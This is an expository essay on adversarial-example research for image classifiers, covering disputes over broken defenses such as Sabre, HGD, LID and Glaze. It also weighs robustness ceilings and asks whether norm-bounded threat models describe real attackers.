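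Stanislav Fort questioned the assumption about 8/255 in the dispute over the multi-resolution defense, after finding the bug that let the attack exceed its limit. In a November 2024 lecture at EPFL, a Swiss university, he showed two images from attacks that stayed within the limit. The defense had classified an altered house as a road and an altered sea as a mountain. Audience members, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly gave the same answers. Fort concluded that some "successful" attacks change what a picture shows, and that benchmarks should not automatically count them as failures of the defense.

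Two images are enough to show that this can happen at 8/255, but not how often. Fort writes that the attacks affected human perception "not infrequently", but gives no number. Fort also chose the images and published no vote counts, and there is no report of how the audience would have labeled the originals. The short list may also have influenced the result. Someone who can't tell what a blurry 32-by-32-pixel picture shows still has to pick something, and "mountain" may have been the best option offered.

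The attackers' reply is no more precise. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) agree that some of their perturbations are interpretable, such as one that makes a cat look more like a dog, but write that "others do not seem to" be interpretable. They didn't test this on people either. They also point out that meaningful-looking perturbations are poor evidence of robustness, since an earlier defense, ME-Net, also produced them and had low robustness.

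For the original claim of 48% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 to hold, the attack would have to change the true class of many images. The defense correctly labels about 64 of every 100 unaltered images and 14 under the corrected attack, so the attack causes about 50 errors. To reach 48%, about 34 of those 50 would have to be cases where the image's true class changed and the model correctly gave the new class, and nobody has shown a rate close to that.

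Finding a clearly invalid image doesn't prove that the model is robust around the original. The same ball may contain another image that people still see as a house and the model classifies as a road. The attack searches for any image that changes the model's answer, so it may return an invalid image even when a valid one exists.

### Counting the invalid images

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* provides the count missing from Fort's dispute, though for a different defense. It examined all 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a leading adversarially trained model misclassified under the standard attacks at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled each altered image and rated their confidence. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence.

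By that rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model, as Fort's audience did. The others were too unclear to recognize. So Fort was right that attacks within the usual limit sometimes change what people see, but people could still recognize the original class in 72% of the images that fooled the model.

Removing the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The higher figure is somewhat generous, because the model may also have failed on a valid image in the same ball. The study was small, and the three people were not independent of the research. They also made mistakes on the unaltered images, so some altered images may have counted as invalid because the originals were hard to recognize.

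Invalid images, where the perturbation changes the correct answer, should become more common as defenses improve. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023), perturbations designed to fool ordinary networks hardly affected people's answers. Perturbations with an l2 size of 30, made using networks adversarially trained for an l2 limit of 3, changed about 90% of people's answers. This suggests that perturbations that fool a robust model are more likely to fool people too, though it doesn't show that labels change within the training limit, because these perturbations were ten times that size.

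Robust models do not necessarily classify images the way people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) paired four robust ImageNet classifiers and generated 1,008 images on which the two models in a pair confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the two models' answers. Each model matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice among the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

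The average had to be one half, because the two models in a pair always gave opposite answers and only one could match a person's choice. The results for 17 other robust models, which weren't used to make the images, are more informative. These models agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The images were new pictures from a generator, so they can't be used to measure how often labels change inside an lp ball. But the results suggest that when a robust model's answer changes, its developers can't assume that people's answers would change too.

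### How high could robust accuracy go?

If some permitted changes alter the label, even a perfect classifier would score below 100%. The three people in the CIFAR-10 study would have averaged 90.46% on the full set of altered test images. This is an upper estimate because it assumes they would have labeled the other 7,371 images correctly. The attack was designed to fool a particular network, and one designed to fool people might lower their score further.

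The same paper extrapolates from many models of different sizes, trained on different amounts of data. It predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The predicted plateau is close to the human estimate, but the best model the researchers trained reached 74%, so the prediction extends far beyond their data.

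In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) derive a much lower ceiling from the overlap between classes. If the same blurry picture could be a cat or the back of a dog, no classifier can always be right about it. Requiring the same answer throughout a ball around each image spreads every class outward and increases the overlap. For CIFAR-10, they calculate that no model can exceed 67.49% certified robust accuracy at an l-infinity limit of only 2/255.

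This estimate is probably too low. A ceiling at 2/255 should also hold at the larger limit of 8/255, but the best models score above 73% there against the strongest known attacks. Those attacks may be failing to find some adversarial examples, but the error is more likely in the ceiling. Zhang and Sun calculated it by estimating how each class is distributed across 3,072 dimensions from a limited number of images, and their method, kernel density estimation, is unreliable in so many dimensions.

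In an April 2026 copy of the RobustBench ranking, the highest robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 was 73.71% under the best known attack on each model. MeanSparse scores 75.28% against the standard attacks but 73.10% against a stronger one. The best models are therefore about 17 points below the human estimate. Invalid images account for some of the gap between today's scores and 100%, but most of it comes from mistakes that people would not make.

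## When a defense is broken, what may its authors change?

A successful attack refutes a particular claim, and the defense's authors are free to make a different one. They can change the defense so that the attack no longer works. They can keep the defense but claim that it resists a different attacker, such as one who doesn't know it is there. Or they can claim that it serves a different purpose. Any of these changes can be reasonable, but the new claim needs its own evidence, and it may be too weak to be useful.

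### Changing the defense

Sabre filters noise from inputs before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier. Diallo and Patras published it at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and claimed it was three times as robust as the best earlier defense. They reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity limit of 8/255, succeeded 11% of the time, down from 29%.

In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, Carlini (2024) pointed to results that no correct test could produce. Sabre's reported accuracy on MNIST was over 60% at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every digit solid gray. A speech classifier with Sabre scored 83.57% on unaltered recordings and 95.68% under attack.

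Diallo and Patras replied that ordinary recordings contain noise too, and that Sabre filters more strongly when there is more of it. Even if so, an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so accuracy under a competent attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy. On the gray images, they accepted the theory but wrote that it doesn't guarantee that any attack method would find such perturbations. No search is necessary here, because the attacker can submit the gray image.

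Attack success was low because one line of code in Sabre's evaluation applied backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), a technique that Athalye and colleagues invented for attacking defenses without a usable gradient. The attacker runs the real defense to get the model's answer but computes the gradient as if a simpler function, often one that leaves the image unchanged, had replaced the defense. Sabre's filter already had a usable gradient, so BPDA gave the attack a worse one. Carlini removed the line and reran the original test. Accuracy on MNIST at a perturbation limit of 0.3 fell below 5%, and then to 0% with 100 search steps instead of 7. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 8/255 also fell to 0%.

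Diallo and Patras acknowledged this result, then released new code that first rounds every value, to 0 or 1 for MNIST and to the nearest tenth for CIFAR-10. They said that they had always intended the rounding as part of Sabre, and had left it out of the paper because it wasn't important. Carlini (2024) objected in a blog post, *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, that the two statements can't both be true. If Sabre is insecure without rounding, the rounding is essential and the paper should have described it.

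The paper had also described Sabre as differentiable from end to end, and ordinary rounding has no usable gradient. The new code therefore used a rounding function of its own. Multiplied out, the published code turns a value s (already scaled by 1 or 10) into

⌊s⌋ + b − c·s

where ⌊s⌋ is s rounded down, b is 1 if the function rounds up and 0 if it doesn't, and c is a small constant. When s rises slightly, the first two terms stay the same and the last one falls, so the slope is −c almost everywhere. The gradient has the wrong sign, and an attacker who follows it moves away from adversarial examples. This time BPDA was the right tool, and adding it took one line. On CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded on every image, although Carlini had to train that model with the authors' code because they had not supplied one.

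On MNIST the attack succeeded only 21% of the time, but that robustness probably comes entirely from rounding, which also protects Binary ABS. A 2017 paper had reported 13% attack success against rounding alone. The comparison is rough, since the older attack may have been weaker. But when Carlini rounded MNIST to the nearest tenth, the attack's success rate went back to 100%.

Rounding to tenths probably offers so little protection on CIFAR-10 because a permitted change of 0.031 can push many values across a rounding boundary. If values are spread evenly, about 63% of them lie within 0.031 of a boundary. Each one that crosses changes by 0.1 after rounding, which is more than three times the attacker's original change.

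Diallo and Patras responded to this second attack by saying that the fix was incomplete for CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks to ask for a description or code, and also asked the conference's program chairs for help. He had received neither a description nor code when he published the attack on May 6, 2024. About three weeks later, Diallo and Patras sent a third version, which changed roughly 300 lines and again included steps that the paper didn't mention. Carlini broke this version by disabling one line.

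Repairing a defense is normal, and the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought scientists were often right to protect a theory by revising the assumptions around it. But the 11% figure was for the published version of Sabre, and the first attack refuted it. A repaired version needs its own figures from a new adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues compare this step to evaluating a model on test data. If the developers adjust the defense again after seeing the result, they need a new test.

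Sabre's authors also narrowed their definition of the attacker. Their paper says that Sabre "is virtually as robust against adaptive attacks as it is against weak attacks". After the break, they explained that they had used "adaptive" to mean choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each input. They wrote that designing an attack against Sabre itself was outside the paper's scope. They also told Carlini that they intended Sabre to resist only the attacks they had tested, not future ones.

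Carlini answered that the paper never says this, and that hundreds of published defenses already resist a fixed list of attacks. Sabre doesn't resist even the attacks on its authors' list, because the first break used one of them, projected gradient descent. Seven steps, the authors' own setting, were enough to reduce accuracy on MNIST to below 5%.

### Changing the attacker

Two defenses published at CVPR 2018, a computer vision conference, raised the question of what a "white-box" attacker knows. Pixel Deflection replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then smooths the image. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) is a network that modifies an image so that the classifier's internal responses match those for the unattacked original. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reduced the accuracy of both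 to 0% on ImageNet, with an l-infinity limit of 4/255 on changes to the image.

Let f be the classifier and D the processing that the defense adds, so the defended model's answer is f(D(x)). An attacker who doesn't know about the defense searches for a change δ that maximizes

loss of f(x + δ)

while an attacker who does know about it maximizes

loss of f(D(x + δ)).

Carlini and Wagner had earlier named attackers who ignore D "oblivious". They know everything about the classifier and nothing about the defense.

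*Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (Liao, Liang and colleagues, 2017) claims in its abstract that its defense, HGD, makes a model more robust to "either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks". A footnote adds that its white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" by Carlini and Wagner's definition. The footnote was already in the first version, in December 2017, four months before the break. Liao and colleagues therefore published the broad claim and the narrow one together, with the narrow one much less prominent, and did not narrow their claim in response to an attack.

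With perturbations limited to 4/255, the undefended classifier had 14.5% accuracy under Liao and colleagues' white-box attacks, and their default version of HGD raised this to 75.2%. Under the same limit, Athalye and Carlini reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0% and made it give a wrong label chosen in advance 100% of the time. They ran standard projected gradient descent through the denoiser and the classifier together, which was possible because HGD is an ordinary network with a usable gradient.

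*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) describes a white-box adversary as one who "can see the weights of the classification model". Its main results are for "white-box attacks" and include 98.0% accuracy against Carlini and Wagner's attack, measured on images the classifier originally got right. But the caption of a table comparing Pixel Deflection with other defenses says the table covers only "Black-box attacks, where the attack model is not aware of the defense techniques". So Liao and colleagues used "white-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier but not the defense, while Prakash and colleagues, in this caption, used "black-box".

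Prakash and colleagues did have better-informed attackers in mind. In their introduction, they warn that attackers can easily defeat a differentiable defense by taking gradients through it, and they present Pixel Deflection's lack of a gradient as an advantage. This argument only makes sense if the attacker knows about the defense, but they report no test against such an attacker. Athalye and Carlini ran such a test using BPDA and forced the label they wanted 97% of the time.

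Prakash and colleagues measured changes to an image by their root-mean-square size and allowed 0.02 to 0.04. The new attack changed each pixel by at most 4/255, which gives a root-mean-square size of at most 0.016. If they used a 0-to-1 pixel scale, that is below their range. The attackers needed more knowledge of the defense, but probably not larger changes.

The 0% results don't refute the narrow claim about oblivious attackers. HGD did perform well against them, and a version of it won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 contest that tested each defense on attacks submitted by other teams. Athalye and Carlini object that the narrow claim has little value. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent. Many earlier defenses could already withstand such an attacker, and any serious attacker would consider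 that there might be a defense. Even a black-box attacker, as Athalye and Carlini use the term, may know which defense is running and lack only its exact parameters.

They thank Prakash and Liao for discussing the defenses with them but record no objection from either. A clearer example of authors who proposed a weaker attacker after a break comes from another 2018 conference, ICLR. Guo and colleagues had defended ImageNet classifiers with methods that included image quilting, which rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean images. They had failed to break quilting with white-box attacks, which they attributed to the random choices it makes at run time. Athalye and colleagues averaged their gradients over many such choices and reduced accuracy to 0%. Guo and colleagues then told them that the defense might be stronger if the attacker lacked complete information about the quilting process.

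Guo and colleagues suggest that their defense "may be stronger" if some of its details stay secret. This is sensible, because a defender could replace a secret collection of patches after a leak. But before anyone could refute the claim, Guo and colleagues would have to say which details stay secret, whether the attacker may query the model, and what accuracy they expect.

### Changing the purpose

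Researchers can also reply that they never offered a defense. At the same ICLR conference, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, proposed a way to tell adversarial examples from ordinary inputs. On a flat sheet of evenly scattered points, the number of neighbors within a distance r grows as r², and in a solid it grows as r³. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is an estimate of that exponent around one point. With distances r₁ to rₖ to the k nearest neighbors, Ma and colleagues compute it as

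LID = −1 / (average of log(rᵢ / rₖ))

They estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) from distances between the network's internal responses to different images, and found that it was higher for adversarial examples than for ordinary or noisy images. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on these values ranked an adversarial example from Carlini and Wagner's attack above a harmless image about 99% of the time.

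Athalye and colleagues found that Ma and colleagues' detector misses adversarial examples made at a high confidence setting, which makes the wrong class win by a wider margin. The attacker didn't need to know about the detector. When Athalye and colleagues asked about this, Ma and colleagues replied that the detector was not intended as a defense.

The published paper partly supports this reply. It says that its main goal is to characterize adversarial examples, and it leaves robust detection under varying confidence to future work. But it also makes a security claim, which its stated goal doesn't withdraw. Ma and colleagues attacked their own detector "in a white-box setting", reported that the attack failed on 95.7% to 100% of images, and concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective doesn't make detection harder.

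The change of purpose doesn't fully answer the attack either. If adversarial examples generally have high LID, high-confidence ones should have it too. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) independently tested examples with different confidence levels and examples built on another network. They concluded that LID has limited ability to characterize adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues' measurements still hold for the low-confidence attacks they used.

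Glaze is a harder case, because people rely on it. It is a free tool from the University of Chicago for artists who don't want image generators to copy their style. A home user can train an existing generator a little further on one artist's pictures and then ask for new pictures in that style. Glaze makes small changes to a picture before the artist posts it, so that a generator trained on it learns a different style. From a realistic charcoal portrait, for example, the generator might learn the style of an abstract painting.

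The roles are reversed here. The artist adds the perturbation, and the attacker tries to remove it or find a way to train a model despite it. A method breaks the defense if it makes copying effective again.

*Glaze* (2023), the paper that introduced the tool, says the tool is "not a permanent solution against AI mimicry" and that future attacks might defeat it. The paper also warns that imitators can still learn a style from pictures posted before Glaze existed. Artists had downloaded the tool more than 740,000 times by June 2023.

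The first published attack, IMPRESS, appeared later that year. Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, ran the attackers' code and reported several limitations. The next attack did more damage. Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, used noisy upscaling, which adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs an ordinary AI upscaler to fill in the detail.

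Hönig and colleagues had people compare imitations learned from cleaned-up pictures with imitations learned from unprotected ones. A success rate of 50% would mean that people had no preference. With noisy upscaling, the median success rate across artists was 40%, and choosing the best of four methods made the results indistinguishable from the unprotected case for most artists. Hönig and colleagues report that Glaze's original evaluation had put the success of such methods at 10% or less. They also found that Glaze often failed against imitators who did not try to remove it.

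In its reply, the Glaze team thanked Hönig and colleagues, confirmed that their attack had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0, and released version 2.1 with added resistance. The team also argued that noisy upscaling destroys part of the artwork along with the protection, especially in faces and textured or high-contrast art. It had first tested its own version of the upscaler, and later acknowledged that the attackers' code produced better images.

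Hönig and colleagues explain the failures differently. In the cases where everyone preferred the imitation from unprotected art, they found that both imitations were clear images but neither matched the artist's style well. Noisy upscaling was least successful for artists whom the generator imitated poorly even without protection. For those artists, a low success rate is better evidence of the generator's limits than of Glaze's protection.

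The team published sample images for version 2.1 and said it provides stronger protection than earlier versions, but gave no success rate to compare with the 40%. Meanwhile, methods for removing such protections have become easier to use. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) analyzes Glaze using LightShed, a trained network that estimates the perturbation in a picture, subtracts it, and scores how likely the picture is to be protected. This approach depends on Glaze's changes having enough in common for a network to learn them, whereas the Glaze website describes them as different for each artwork and hard to reverse-engineer.

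*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that general-purpose image models can outperform specialized removal tools. Against Mist, a protection similar to Glaze, such a model reached 74.6% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 48.2% for a specialized attack guided by clean pictures. The result suggests that an imitator needs less and less skill to attack this kind of tool, though it doesn't settle how well Glaze 2.1 works.

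### Protection for pictures already published

The Glaze team says its "key difference of opinion" with Hönig and colleagues is whether imperfect protection is worth having. It compares Glaze to virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers keep finding ways past them. It says artists will update their tools and "re-glaze their images as needed".

The comparison leaves out a difference in timing. An improved spam filter protects every message that arrives afterward, but an improved version of Glaze does nothing for pictures that someone has already downloaded. An artist can replace the copy on a personal website but not the copies on other people's computers. In this respect Glaze is more like encryption, where an eavesdropper can store a message today and read it once someone breaks the cipher. A picture protected and downloaded when Glaze came out in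 March 2023 had at most about 15 months before noisy upscaling became public.

A fifteen-month delay may still help artists. They lose commissions month by month, so a delay reduces their total loss even if the protection eventually fails. Many imitators are also casual users who may not bother with an extra step to get around it. The team presents Glaze as some protection until laws and regulations catch up. For an artist who would have posted the same pictures anyway, the only drawbacks of imperfect protection are some computing time and slightly visible changes, mostly in flat colors and smooth backgrounds.

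An artist who trusts Glaze may post 50 pictures that would otherwise have stayed offline, and those pictures become permanently vulnerable once an attack on that version appears. Hönig and colleagues warn of this, writing that the tools provide "a false sense of security". The Glaze team replies that most or all artists understand that this is an ongoing battle, but cites no survey. A useful survey would ask artists whether they publish work that they would have withheld without Glaze.

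The benefit of protection also depends on how much an artist has already posted. Someone with hundreds of unprotected pictures online gains little from protecting the next one, since imitators can train on the old ones. A newcomer can gain more, but can also lose more by trusting a version that soon fails.

### A working test for narrower claims

When a break leaves only a narrower version of a claim standing, it helps to ask whether the authors stated that version beforehand, whether anyone can still refute it, and whether anyone needs it.

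| Narrower claim | Stated before the break? | Can it still be refuted? | Who needs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabre resists the attacks in its paper | No | Yes, and the first break refuted it | Hardly anyone |
| HGD resists attackers who don't know about it | Yes, in a footnote | Yes | Few defenders |
| Quilting may be stronger if its details are secret | No | Not without details and a figure | Possibly some defenders |
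| LID characterizes adversarial examples | Alongside a claim of robustness | Yes, and it fails for some attacks | Researchers |
| Glaze gives temporary protection | Yes | Not without a version, an attack and a figure | Some artists |

The timing of a claim matters more for judging the evidence than for judging anyone's honesty. A claim made after a break can still be right, and Guo and colleagues' suggestion may be an example.

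An early claim isn't necessarily useful, either. The footnote in the HGD paper makes the paper's claim about oblivious attackers legitimate, but few defenders can assume that attackers will never suspect a filter. People who read only the abstract would also have missed the footnote.

Glaze does best on the first and third questions and worst on the second. "Not a permanent solution" is honest advice, but it would be true whether the protection lasted ten years or failed tomorrow. The team could name the version, the removal method and the result, so that others could check its claim. For example, it might say that when imitators use noisy upscaling on pictures protected by version 2.1, people prefer the resulting imitations to ones from unprotected art in no more than 20% of comparisons. Artists could use such a figure to decide what to post, as long as the team told them when a new attack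 made it outdated.

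## Do norm-bounded threat models describe real attackers?

Most defenses against adversarial examples claim robustness within an lp ball. Papers usually state this limit in advance, and anyone can try to refute the claim, but it is less clear who needs this kind of robustness. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues found the same basic rules in well over fifty papers, many of which cited security as a motive, but knew of none that had used those rules to protect a real system.

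In a norm-bounded threat model, the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the test data and may change it by up to ε. Gilmer and colleagues object that many real attackers choose their own starting point or don't have one, and that few need to keep the change small.

### Five levels of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the model, starting with the most restricted.

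| Level | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks real to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
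| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

The usual lp limit best fits attacks that must be indistinguishable from the original input, but it fits even those poorly, because shifting an image by one pixel can far exceed the limit while being barely visible.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the altered input had to be indistinguishable from the original. They found none. Attackers often benefit from subtlety, because they can deny what they did or continue longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who can't find an invisible change that works can make a visible one or start from a different input.

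### Pirated video, spam and malware

Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match does have an original to work from. The stream has to be watchable and get past an automated system that compares it with the official broadcast. But viewers will put up with a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, and Gilmer and colleagues note that pirates already use such tricks. These changes are far larger than 8/255, so a detector certified at that limit would have no guarantee against them.

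Spammers can write each message from scratch, as long as it delivers the advertisement, so they have no original to stay close to. Spammers and filter designers also respond to each other repeatedly. When spammers began misspelling the words that filters looked for, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed a filter to handle misspellings. Gilmer and colleagues praise this work because it addressed an attack that people were using, although the filter could still fail against other attacks. They also exempt from their criticism an earlier spam paper with an l0 limit, because it gave a realistic reason for the limit. They object to limits in any norm that lack such a reason.

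Malware authors control the whole file, which only has to run and do its damage. Some already encrypt the harmful part and randomize the code that decrypts it. Two defense papers assumed the attacker would change only a few features of a randomly chosen malicious program, and Gilmer and colleagues find this implausible.

An lp ball can also be too large for such systems. A malware detector might describe a program by features such as its size and the functions it calls, and some combinations of these don't correspond to any working program. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about detecting intruders on computer networks, where the features are highly correlated and constrained. An attack that relies on an impossible combination can disprove a claim of lp robustness even though a real attacker couldn't use it.

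### The knocked-over stop sign

Papers on adversarial examples often describe an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Designing the alteration takes expertise, and it may not work on a particular car's model. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which defeats any classifier, from any angle and in any light. Wind also blows signs over, so designers have to make cars safe at intersections with no visible sign, whether or not they defend against adversarial examples.

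The argument is weaker for attackers who want to avoid attention or affect many cars. The next driver can see and report a fallen sign, while a subtly altered one could stay up for months. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety sometimes strengthens an attack. Carlini and colleagues question the example because real attackers may have little financial reason to harm self-driving cars.

In an even simpler attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. A defense that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes this attack easier. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on 0.5% of such images, so the attack would take about 200 tries on average. The most robust defended classifier is wrong on 6.4%, so the attack would take about 16.

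Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, set out a different view in a separate section. Goodfellow argued that for security, the share of random images a model gets wrong matters less than whether attackers can find errors easily and use them repeatedly. A single gradient step finds an error on most undefended models. Developers should therefore choose a model according to the conditions they expect, including how often an attacker will be present. If attackers supply a share q of the inputs, overall accuracy is

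(1 − q) × accuracy on unaltered images + q × accuracy under attack

The defended CIFAR-10 model is 93.6% accurate on unaltered images and 75.28% accurate under attack. If the ordinary model scores 99.5% and 0%, the defended one is more accurate overall once more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. An attack rate that high is plausible for a spam filter but not for an app that sorts vacation photographs. The calculation assumes that every attacker stays within the lp limit and that all errors are equally harmful.

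### Reasons to study the problem anyway

Carlini and colleagues, who include Goodfellow and Mądry, agree that lp threat models are "highly limited" but defend working on them because an lp limit gives researchers a well-defined score to estimate. Researchers can then compare defenses and refute false claims. The limit also saves them from labeling every altered image.

A limit based on content has neither advantage. A blog reply to Gilmer and colleagues, also titled *Motivating the rules of the game for adversarial example research*, suggests that defining which changes preserve the content may be as hard as learning the correct model. Tramèr and colleagues later proved a similar result about distance measures.

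According to Gilmer and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the lp score meant it as a toy problem and hoped its solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly for the score, and they didn't seem to carry over. To illustrate this, Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry's MNIST model, which nobody had broken within its l-infinity limit of 0.3. They let the attacker change any pixel by any amount, except those within two steps of a bright stroke. The digits stayed readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked well, with a median of six attempts before an error, and it needed no knowledge of the model.

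Gilmer and colleagues suggest testing models on kinds of change that the developers left out of training. For example, a defender might train on rotations and noise, then test on lines and altered backgrounds. Performance on these held-out changes is easier to measure reliably than worst-case robustness, but it gives less information about an attacker who searches for the worst change. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that such testing is unlikely to be a complete answer to an intelligent adversary.

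Carlini and colleagues also study lp robustness to test how badly a system can fail and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. For both purposes, the "attacker" is just a method of searching for errors, not a real adversary.

The 2019 paper *Adversarial examples are not bugs, they are features* used small perturbations in this way. The researchers slightly altered pictures so that a network mistook each one for another class, then labeled each picture with that class. The labels look wrong to a person, yet a new network trained on these pictures could classify ordinary test images. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart, although people can't see them.

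In a response to Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues in *Distill*, Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer argued that researchers should stop concentrating on small perturbations. They cited a test in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues fully agreed that lp-bounded changes are a very small part of what models should withstand. But they said their subject was whether models rely on the same features as people, and that any other useful patterns people can't make sense of would only strengthen their case.

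This is a good defense of the research, and it would hold even if no criminal ever made an adversarial example. It doesn't justify presenting an lp score as evidence of security. The score may still indicate something about ordinary reliability, since *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Gilmer et al., 2019) gives evidence that adversarial examples and errors on noisy images have the same underlying cause. The result for foggy images is a warning that improving one kind of reliability can damage another.

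### Is lp robustness a minimum requirement?

Carlini and colleagues also argue that lp robustness is necessary but not sufficient for security. A model that fails against lp-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too.

Let B be the set of changes inside the lp ball, and S the set of changes that a real attacker can make. If S contains everything in B, then robust accuracy R satisfies

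R(S) ≤ R(B)

Robustness to small lp perturbations is necessary for security, though not sufficient, even if no real attacker has to stay inside the lp ball or would choose to. A pirate who can crop a video can also add faint noise to it, so a detector that faint noise can fool is not secure against pirates.

The argument depends on the real attacker being able to make every change in the ball. Malware authors may not be able to if some of those changes would stop the program from working. Someone with a few stickers can't shift every pixel in a car's camera image by a chosen amount. The argument also fails where a permitted change alters the correct label, because a model counted as failing there may be right.

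Even where the inequality holds, R(B) is only an upper bound on accuracy against real attackers, and raising it may not raise that accuracy. Mądry's MNIST model does far better than an undefended network within its limit of 0.3, but it scores 0% against an attacker who can repaint the background. So a break within the lp limit is better evidence about security than a successful defense is, because the break shows that a capable attacker could probably succeed, and such an attacker might still get past a successful defense in another way.

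Calling lp robustness "necessary" also assumes that the goal is to withstand every possible attacker. A company may only want to keep its losses low at a reasonable cost. It can do that with a vulnerable model if attackers don't look for adversarial examples, or if other safeguards catch those examples.

### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers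 found tricks known for decades.

This is useful evidence about ordinary criminals, but it could easily miss skilled ones. The sample contained only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If someone used gradients well enough to get a page classified as harmless with high confidence, that page would not have been in the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues are careful about this, and wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in their conference slides in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

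They also describe how Facebook detects spam. Events pass through several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques, so an attacker has to do more than fool one model. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries, and few events reach the layer where deep learning is most useful. The final decision isn't immediate, so attackers can't easily tell what gave them away.

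The effort an attack takes is hard to measure. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners submitted last, so the attack with fewer queries may have taken more human work. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from four leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human labor.

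Later publications mostly support their view, though with little new data on incidents. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics attacked production systems without malice, and it is unclear who else would want to attack them. *A No-Defense Defense*, the 2026 paper on network intrusions, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this.

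*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) points out that attackers also have other options. According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks concerns inputs that fool a finished model, while practitioners worry most about stolen models and poisoning (tampering with the training data).

Adversarial examples may still be dangerous, because attackers can find them without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes to a file, keeps the best one and repeats. This would probably take more attempts than following a gradient, but it needs no access to the model's parameters. Criminals may also be using old tricks only because they still work. If defenders stop those tricks, adversarial examples could become the easiest option left.

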